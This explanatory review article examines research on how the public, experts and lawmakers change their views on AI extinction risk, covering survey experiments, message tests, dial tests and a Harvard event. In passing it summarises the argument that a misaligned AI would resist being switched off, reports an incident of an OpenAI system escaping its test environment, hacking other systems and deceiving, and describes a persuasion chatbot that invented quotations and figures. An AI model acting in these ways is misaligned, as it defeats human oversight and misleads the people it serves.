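# How the Public, Experts and Lawmakers Change Their Views on AI Risk When Informed About It

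## What counts as changing one's mind about AI risk, and how it is measured

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. In the past few years, researchers and campaigners have presented arguments about this risk to survey panels, lecture audiences, forecasters and lawmakers. The findings can look contradictory on whether learning the case that advanced AI is dangerous changes people's views, and whether those changes have any further effect. This is partly because "changing one's mind" can mean several things, and most research teams measure only one or two of them.

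The argument that AI poses a serious risk starts with the fact that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Engineers train such systems instead of writing them line by line, and nobody can reliably check that a trained system has the goals its makers intended. A system with slightly wrong goals that planned much better than we do would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, and humanity might not get a second chance to get it right. Some of the people who build these systems accept this argument. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on making AI systems do what their makers intend, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence,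 according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Sceptics dispute nearly every step of the argument. Whether present methods will lead to superintelligence, and how soon, is an open question. Large language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than the older theory assumed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard event where this objection came up. Killing everyone would also be hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from pursuing them. The probability estimates rest on judgement, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Some critics also think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

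### Six outcomes that get mixed up

- The risk estimate is the probability a person gives for extinction or lasting loss of control. Many people call it p(doom).
- Worry is how much the subject troubles someone from day to day. It is quite possible to hold a high estimate and sleep well.
- Priority is the rank a person gives the problem beside others, such as war or climate change.
- Support for a policy means backing a particular measure, for instance a pause on some kinds of AI development.
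- Costly action takes money, time or the use of one's own name: donating, signing a petition, calling a legislator.
- A binding decision creates an enforceable rule, a legal duty that some authority can back with inspections, fines or bans. A voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce, falls short of that even when a government makes it.

Most of the research measures only opinions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies and reported that 88% of the survey questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, 7% concerned behaviour and 4% concerned emotions.

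Opinion and behaviour do not always change together. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the first, chatbots told to rely on information raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other instructions. Yet the two groups signed at almost the same rate, 12 and 13 percentage points above the rate for people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second experiment, the information-heavy approach was among the best of eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 percentage points. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

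How far this applies to AI risk is a guess. The petitions were about subjects such as democratic reform and animal welfare, and signing one is among the easiest actions a person can take. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they compared only fifteen conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

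Many surveys base their question about priority on a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its gist is that the world should treat lowering the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The Center, an American non-profit, wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. It published the sentence on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that Meta's leaders had not signed.

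Different teams use the same wording, so they can compare their results, which is rare in this field. But the sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both agree with it. Agreement also tells us little about worry. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) put agreement among US adults at 59%, while 68% would say that they worried at most a little about AI's possible harms in daily life. Those who disagreed often thought other problems were more important. Signing the sentence also doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, and it created no rule when Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, signed it.

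### How far should evidence move someone?

The standard rule for revising a probability, Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a person starts with a risk estimate of 10%. That is one chance for the danger against nine, or odds of 1 to 9. She then meets a piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the danger is real as it would be otherwise. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)

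Her odds become 2 to 9, which is 2 out of 11, or about 18%. The multiplier, here 2, is the likelihood ratio. To reach 50% from her starting odds of 1 to 9, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.

The same evidence can change people's estimates of a risk by very different amounts, depending on where they start. Evidence that doubles the odds should move someone from 25% to 40%, but someone at 0.1% only to 0.2%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they are now further apart in percentage points, so a disagreement that survives a debate doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn.

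People easily forget the bottom half of the ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the danger were not real. An author on a book tour would give the same lecture either way, so the fact that it took place has a ratio near 1 and should not change anyone's view. Only facts or arguments in the lecture that listeners had not already taken into account should do that. People who know the subject well should therefore change their views less than newcomers, even when the speaker is right.

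Kestin and Soares also report likelihood ratios. Of the 15 people in their audience who had known only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their risk estimate and none lowered it. If rises and falls were equally likely, all nine changes would be rises once in 512 times, which is why Kestin and Soares give a ratio of 512 to 1 for this group. The ratio is strong evidence that the group's answers moved upwards, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

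### Why information may fail, or mislead

In some groups, people who are unconcerned about AI risk plainly do not lack the facts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs prediction tournaments, describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. The 22 participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on it. By the end, in Karger's judgement, the two camps understood each other's arguments, but their estimates, which started at 25% and 0.1%, had barely converged. He attributes the gap to different long-run expectations and to broader views about how the world works, such as whether regulators generally do their job. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*,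 report a similar stalemate after four months of discussion in a larger tournament. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had any effect.

A less charitable explanation is that people defend commitments they already have. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world, so they are likely to dismiss a message about extinction. They are advocates looking for a better campaign message, and the psychology they cite comes mostly from other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising. They also have to explain why warnings of mortal danger persuaded the AI safety community, and their answer, that its members are unusual people,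 is a bit convenient. Still, commitments can certainly keep people from changing their minds, and researchers who have spent ten years warning about AI have as much to defend as those who have spent that time building it.

People may also follow messengers they trust and pay little attention to the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues point to election research from the 1940s onwards, which found that voters took their cue from respected people in their own communities. The Center for AI Safety appeals to this kind of trust with its list of signatures. People also discount warnings from messengers they distrust. Axios reported that many observers took Hubinger's figure for a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. For someone who thinks the company would issue such warnings whether or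 not they were true, the likelihood ratio is about 1. Relying on trusted messengers is not foolish when the subject is this technical, but it means that a trusted person who is mistaken will change people's minds about as effectively as one who is right.

These accounts lead to different predictions, which researchers can test. If people lack facts, information should change the views of newcomers but not of the well-informed. If the messenger matters most, the same text should have a different effect when it is attributed to someone else. If people are defending commitments, a warning should have the least effect, or even backfire, among those with the most to lose by accepting it.

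### The designs and their usual faults

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different information. The treatment effect is the average difference in answers between people who saw a piece of information and people who did not. Because random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, the information is the likely cause of the difference. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used this method to test framing, which means presenting the same subject with a different emphasis. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Most such experiments measure the effect within minutes, among people who are already taking a survey.

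A before-and-after study asks the same people the same questions before and after a talk or video, usually without a comparison group. It suits real events, but it can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of everything else about the event. A deliberative poll adds a random sample of the public, balanced briefing papers, small-group discussion and questions to experts. Most citizens will never have time to study the matter, but the result suggests what they might think if they did.

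In a repeated poll, the pollster asks new samples of people the same question every month or year. This shows how overall opinion shifts, but not who changed their mind or why. Such polls are scarce. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. A field experiment also randomly assigns people to groups, but studies them in their ordinary lives, for example by sending legislators different messages and counting who replies. Binding decisions are usually too few to study with these methods, so researchers write case histories, which reconstruct what a government or company did after a warning. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so whether it caused the response remains open to dispute.

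One of four recurring faults is the demand effect, in which people change their answers to match what they guess the researcher or speaker wants to hear. Kestin and Soares concede that people who had just listened to a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to report higher numbers, and that anonymous polling only partly reduces this pressure. One of the two gave the talk, which probably made the problem worse.

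Anchoring occurs when a number or answer scale that respondents have just seen influences their estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. Others from the same sample filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying by lightning, and their median was 1 in 30 million. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about whether the format or the examples caused the difference. Either way, a public risk estimate of a few per cent is easily changed by how the question is asked, and a rise of a few points after a video may be smaller than that effect.

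Self-selection means that the people who take part differ from those who do not. This is obvious at a public lecture on human extinction but less obvious in a survey of experts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American that he declined to answer one such survey because many of its questions took the existential-risk view for granted (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If enough doubters do the same, the survey overstates concern. Dropout can also skew the results. About 180 people attended the Harvard event, but only 89 can be matched across both questionnaires. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, by one reader's count, 19% of the superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) and 51% of the experts left before the end.

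A study could avoid all four faults and still leave open whether the people who changed their minds were right to. Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of eight petitions, assigned at random. The petitions' causes do not contradict one another, so all eight might deserve support, but the chatbots could persuade people without anyone first establishing that. Similarly, if a lecture raises an audience's risk estimates, or a sceptic's lecture lowers them, the change shows only that the lecture was persuasive. Agreement among careful people is better evidence that a view is right, though weaker than one would like for events this rare. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that forecasters don't yet know how to elicit probabilities for very unlikely events, and that the figures in his own tournament could be too high or too low.

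## Randomised experiments on the public

In most randomised experiments on AI risk, people from an online panel read a short text, and on average their answers move slightly towards the text's position. How much we can conclude from this depends on which answers move, whether participants were also given the opposing case, and whether an irrelevant text would have had the same effect.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

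Some prominent institutions have complained that warnings about existential risk distract from more immediate problems. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles risk, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

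Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on ordinary people in three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines, all about either catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news items, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

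The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one person in four choosing the next point up while everyone else's answer stays the same. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third experiment, where the rise was 0.31, or about half as large relative to the length of the scale. The ten-point result was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69, and testing that many will produce a few striking results by chance.

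For the capability ratings, respondents judged how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" the problem, so a high rating could come from someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. But the rise in concern they describe is a rise in capability ratings. The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, which is a weaker finding than a rise in people's estimates of the risk.

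People who had read about catastrophe mostly did not rate present harms lower than the control group did, which suggests that the warnings didn't distract them from those harms. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms were 0.18 points higher in the first experiment and a statistically insignificant 0.12 points higher in the third. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

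One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how significant present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten. After adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The same question in the third experiment showed a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The drop was probably due to chance, although the third experiment was not an exact repeat, because its participants were all American and rated every statement instead of one from each category. The article's title, which denies any distraction, slightly overstates the evidence.

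Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. This is strange if the catastrophe is human extinction. Perhaps they rated everything as high-impact, or didn't picture the catastrophe very concretely. Either way, this is a reason to be careful when interpreting survey answers about extinction.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the ways people treat AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That is a separate question, because a committee with time for one hearing has to pick one subject even if its members are worried about two.

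The institutional claim also depends on more steps than people usually acknowledge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out some of them. For example, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, or give technology executives a bigger role in policy, and this would then have to draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and probably explains much of the talk of extinction too. More investment also need not mean less attention to harm. The suspicion about executives is harder to dismiss, since executives who resist regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves certainly could distract from present harms. It is unclear, though, whether talk of extinction made them prominent. Finding out would require a study of hearings, grants and draft laws rather than a survey experiment.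 Hoes is suitably modest in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

### Longer texts, larger effects

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some participants read a single sentence about either how AI could make people safer and improve their lives or how it could bring dangers and end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference to support.

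An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 tested whole articles. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans on a panel that matched the census for age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing else, while the others also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as health care, jobs, public safety and schools. On schools, for instance, the article about benefits promised personal tuition, and the one about risks warned that students might never learn to write.

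The article on risks lowered support for the further development of AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised it by only 0.24. The article on risks also made people think federal regulation was more important, by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits had no clear effect on this. People who read about the risks also had less faith that science can overcome problems and agreed more strongly that scientists should understand everything that might go wrong before releasing more AI.

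So the article about risks changed support for development roughly three times as much as the article about benefits. But the comparison between readers and non-readers is flawed, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, and the control group had no article to skim. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. If the groups started out the same size, about a third of the intended readers are missing, and those who remained were presumably more patient. This could have made both articles look more persuasive than they were.

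The finding that good news about AI doesn't change support for regulation may not generalise, either. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment, and the positive message lowered support for regulation. The effect may depend on which benefits people read about and what the regulation is for.

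These experiments also provide little evidence about extinction in particular. The gloomy article in the *Science Communication* study dealt mostly with everyday subjects, and it covered so many that nobody can tell which one caused the effect. Participants who were given something to read saw only one side of the argument.

### What counterarguments do

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked Americans for a risk estimate, showed them one argument that AI is dangerous, and then asked for the estimate again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four such polls with about 570 people in all, 500 of them in the main one. The group calls the work a "small and scrappy poll" and says it did no careful error checking. It is still one of the more informative studies here because the researchers, almost by accident, listed counterarguments and included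 an argument that had nothing to do with the danger.

Participants saw one of eleven arguments, each a few lines long. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the ten real ones with some objections. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because we are cleverer and better at working together, so an AI with superior abilities would come to dominate us. One objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them.

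In the first poll, people saw objections below the argument. Of the 40 people whose answers AI Impacts reports, 21 lowered their risk estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 80 polls. Many of those who lowered their estimate still said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the objections, and in later polls estimates rose overall.

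People's estimates didn't rise much. In the main poll, which included no objections, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise among those who had seen a real argument was about 1.3 percentage points. With roughly 100 rises and 75 falls, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in fourteen.

A person who reads a four-line summary of the case for AI risk and a few objections to it could reasonably end up less worried than before. Most people have already heard from films and the news that AI might turn on us, so the summary may add little to what they know, while the objections may be new to them. It therefore needn't be embarrassing for humanity that a few objections could reverse the result, though a reader of the post found it so.

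The objections may also have swayed people because they came last and nobody answered them. The same reader suggested following each objection with a reply, to test whether people respond to what an objection says or merely to its presence. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, estimates rose even though objections came up, but a speaker was there to answer them and there was no control group.

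AI Impacts also didn't randomly assign people to see objections or not. It compared separate polls, and the one with objections was very small. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the argument, the objections, both or neither. Until someone runs one, it's a fair guess that experiments with one-sided texts overstate the effect the same texts would have in a real debate, where someone usually objects.

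### Did the experts' 5% act as an anchor?

The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising risk estimates. This was surprising because people who want the public to take AI risk seriously often cite experts. The result doesn't necessarily mean that the public doesn't care what experts think.

But according to one reader's comment, the argument told participants that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The version in AI Impacts' list of arguments gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. Before seeing any argument, participants gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate.

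This might be anchoring, in which case any number would have had the same effect. It might also be deference, in which case people lowered their estimates because they learned that experts were less worried than they were. Both explanations predict the same fall, so the poll can't show which is right. A better test would attribute the 5% to experts for some people and to a random stranger for others. If estimates fell just as far in both groups, the number would be acting as an anchor. Another reader, commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, proposed quoting individuals with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, with the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun for comparison.

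Hearing that experts put the chance of extinction at 5% is unlikely to make someone who already says 24% more worried about extinction. It might still make her more worried about the experts, because 5% is a terrible figure for an industry to report about its own product. She could therefore lower her estimate while becoming more willing to support regulation. AI Impacts asked only about the estimate, so its results can't show whether this happened.

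### An argument about music

AI Impacts introduced all its arguments, including the control, with the same words, as arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity. The control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

The music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising risk estimates, ahead of two of the ten real arguments, but third from the top for how compelling it seemed. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the hope that the public can tell a good argument from random noise.

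The ratings of how compelling people found the arguments look close to useless. One reader suggested that people judged the music argument on what it said. AI probably will change how people make music, and the question didn't specify what the argument was meant to be compelling for. If so, the participants answered reasonably, but the ratings are still a poor measure. A campaign that tested its messages by asking people how compelling they were might end up with something like the music argument.

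The changes in estimates were a little more reliable, since the arguments that AI Impacts itself thought weakest mostly did badly, but they were noisy too. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness while cutting their estimate from 26% to 0%. If AI Impacts divided participants evenly, about 45 people saw each argument in the main poll, of whom roughly nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it. A couple of people changing their answers could rearrange much of the ranking.

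The control also affects how to read the average rise of 1.3 points. Some people will give a different number the second time whatever they read in between, and some will guess that the researcher expects a rise. Any rise that the music argument produced must be subtracted from the 1.3 points before the rest can be attributed to the case for AI risk. Most experiments on the subject compare people who read a warning with people who read nothing, so their results can't be corrected this way.

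The answer format changed the numbers too. Participants typed a percentage, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers most often, both up and down, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

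Because people chose ranges using buttons, their recorded estimates could also change only in jumps. AI Impacts converted each range to a single number, roughly the geometric mean of its two ends, so 1–5% counted as about 2% and 5–25% as about 11%. Moving from the first range to the second added nine points to a person's estimate. If one person in seven did this and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 1.3 points. The conversion may also explain why the median starting estimate was 11%.

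A more basic doubt is whether people's percentages mean much. The question asked about the chance that humanity would go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", and one reader complained that he couldn't tell how bad the second outcome would be. Another pointed out that people often misunderstand probability questions. Some people who are told that a group is 70% engineers and 30% lawyers will say that a person picked from it at random is equally likely to be either. A third reader thought the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

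The results are so noisy that the ranking of arguments deserves only a little weight, but its pattern is suggestive. The three arguments that raised estimates most were that AI might give some people enough power to bring about a future everyone else would find catastrophic, that it might help people develop other dangerous technologies, and that events might move too fast for humans to control. All three are about human activity getting out of hand. Arguments about AI as a rival agent with its own goals ranked lower, which is awkward for campaigners who worry mainly about that risk.

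### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment on the tone of messages about AI risk, which she ran with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fear article covered only the danger, the hope article focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

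The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fear article answered 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who answered 1 was a third of the control group's.

Tone had less effect on support for regulation. Roniger asked whether people would want a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. It was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Her analysis suggests that readers found the hope article more credible and were more likely to believe regulation would work, which made up for the article being less frightening. This is plausible, since people have little reason to support a rule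 they expect to fail.

By contrast, the fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased the number of people who said they would read more about the risks or bring them up in conversation.

Roniger acknowledges that this was her first study of this kind and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader also pointed out that she used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the differences. She found that frightened people supported regulation more, but she randomised only which article people read, so it is unclear whether fear caused the support or people who already wanted regulation were more easily frightened.

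Even so, her results are hard to reconcile with the theory that reminders of death make people dismiss the message, at least for the first few minutes. Readers of the fear article were the most concerned of all, whereas a backlash should have left them no more concerned than the control group. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines didn't backfire either.

### Why extinction came last in a message test

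Trippenbach and colleagues, who put forward that theory, ran an experiment on 20 and 21 October 2025 that tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

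Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second worst in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the existential risk theme fails to mobilise concern or action among the general public.

The test can't show this, because a forced ranking puts some message last even if every message would move people. There was no control group that saw no messages, so nobody knows whether either the extinction messages or the jobs messages had any effect. People also judged how compelling each message was, which is the same kind of question on which AI Impacts' music argument scored highly.

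Each theme also had only three messages, so the way one was written could lower the whole theme's score. The mental health average was low largely because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

The theme that won may not get people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. This is a serious problem for a campaign that wants people to call their representatives, and a ranking of messages would not reveal it.

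This test disagrees with the others less than it appears to, because the researchers measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi's main results and the AI Impacts polls are about beliefs. Roniger asked about beliefs, policies and what people intended to do, and the *Science Communication* researchers asked about general support for AI and for regulating it. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between messages. Someone could read a warning about extinction, raise her estimate of the risk, and still say, without contradicting herself, that the message about her job was more compelling.

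Beliefs about risk and support for regulation also diverged within a single study. Roniger reports that the Republicans in her sample saw higher risks from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. If they object to regulators, raising their risk estimates further might not increase their support much.

These experiments hardly measured behaviour, so they provide very little evidence on whether reading about extinction makes people do anything. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results. Roniger measured only intentions, which people can declare without acting on them.

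### A real incident

All of these texts came out before the summer of 2026, when campaigners got a new kind of evidence from dial tests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. These were not randomised experiments, and the polling firm wrote the summary itself.

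In the July round, participants were told that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Before the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the script with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI system escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger now seemed real to them, whereas in July it had seemed like scaremongering. According to Engagious, the change had a sizable persuasive effect.

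This is what one would expect if people treat an incident as evidence but an executive's warning as something he might say anyway. It fits poorly with the idea that the public can't take in abstract dangers at all. But Engagious also made other changes to the August script, adding an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction and replacing an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that it dehumanises them. The participants were probably different people too, and they met a few weeks later, after more news. A randomised experiment in which half the participants read about the executives and half about the incident would be cheap and would show whether the incident is more persuasive.

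Human extinction is also a far more extreme outcome than a hacking incident. The incident is good evidence that companies can lose control of an AI system temporarily, but much weaker evidence that they could lose control of one permanently. A group that becomes more worried about both after hearing the story may be right to worry more about temporary loss of control but too quick to worry more about permanent loss.

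One finding from July is that participants supported six specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems and mandatory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more open to particular rules. People may therefore back a safety law without first raising their risk estimates.

### Chatbots that argue the case

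A chatbot, unlike an article, can answer each reader's own objection. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) announced a chatbot built to persuade people that AI is likely to kill everyone. After a reply, it asks users how helpful the answer was, from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which runs the chatbot, displays the words "This approach works" above the results, which were an average of 4.46 out of 10 and a median of 5 across 24 ratings.

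The ratings don't establish that. The low end of the scale measures helpfulness and the high end measures persuasion, so a 5 is hard to interpret. There was no comparison group and no estimate from before the conversation. People who rate a chatbot are unlikely to be typical of those who use it, as MikhailSamin acknowledges. At least one zero came from a person who already agreed, and some of the high marks came from AI safety researchers, who presumably already agreed too.

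Talking to a chatbot about any topic might also change people's views of AI, because they find the experience impressive or disappointing. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned 220 participants to have a short conversation with one or not (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). The conversation affected how people felt about that kind of system but not about AI in general. If this still holds, a chatbot that changes people's view of AI risk does so through what it tells them.

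Readers of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* worried about what its chatbot told them. One asked it for evidence and got dead links, an invented quotation and a survey figure of 69% that was not in the paper it cited. He called it a "lying propaganda bot". MikhailSamin replied that the chatbot had also said, in the same conversation, that surveys do not show most researchers expecting extinction, and that nearly all its conversations were about arguments rather than surveys. This is only a partial defence, because a user who can't tell which figures are real may still come away with the wrong ones.

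Another reader asked whether the same method would work for a false belief, such as the danger of vaccines. MikhailSamin answered that the method depends on being right, but he keeps the chatbot's instructions private because he fears someone could adapt them to argue for anything. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) supports his fear more than his answer. In its three experiments, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. When the chatbot argued for the theories, it was able to convince people that they were true.

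For AI risk, a fair test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues AI is dangerous, one that argues it isn't, or one that discusses an unrelated topic.

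## Surveys before and after a talk or video

Outside research panels, people usually encounter the case for AI risk in a lecture, a video or an article. Several teams have surveyed people before and after one of these. Kestin and Soares did the most detailed study, of a Harvard event on 11 March 2026.

### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. He discussed it for the next 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

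Before and after the event, attendees could answer an anonymous survey on their phones. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 20–40%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and 89 can be matched across both.

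Among the 89 people, the mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but a few people can cause a jump that large because the median can only move from one range's midpoint to the next. At least a few people must have moved by more than one range, since the mean could have risen by at most 5.8 points if everyone who moved had gone to a neighbouring range.

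The share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction also rose, from 73% to 85%, and the share who felt very or completely confident in their risk estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

### Where 3,734 to 1 comes from

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. They calculate it from the 35 people who changed their answers. One hypothesis is that rises and falls were equally likely, so each change had a probability of 0.5. The other is that each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being a rise, or about 83%. The ratio between them is:

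(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ 0.5^35 ≈ 3,734

This makes the result look stronger than it is, because Kestin and Soares took the figure of 29 in 35 from the same data they tested it on. No other probability could have fitted those data as well.

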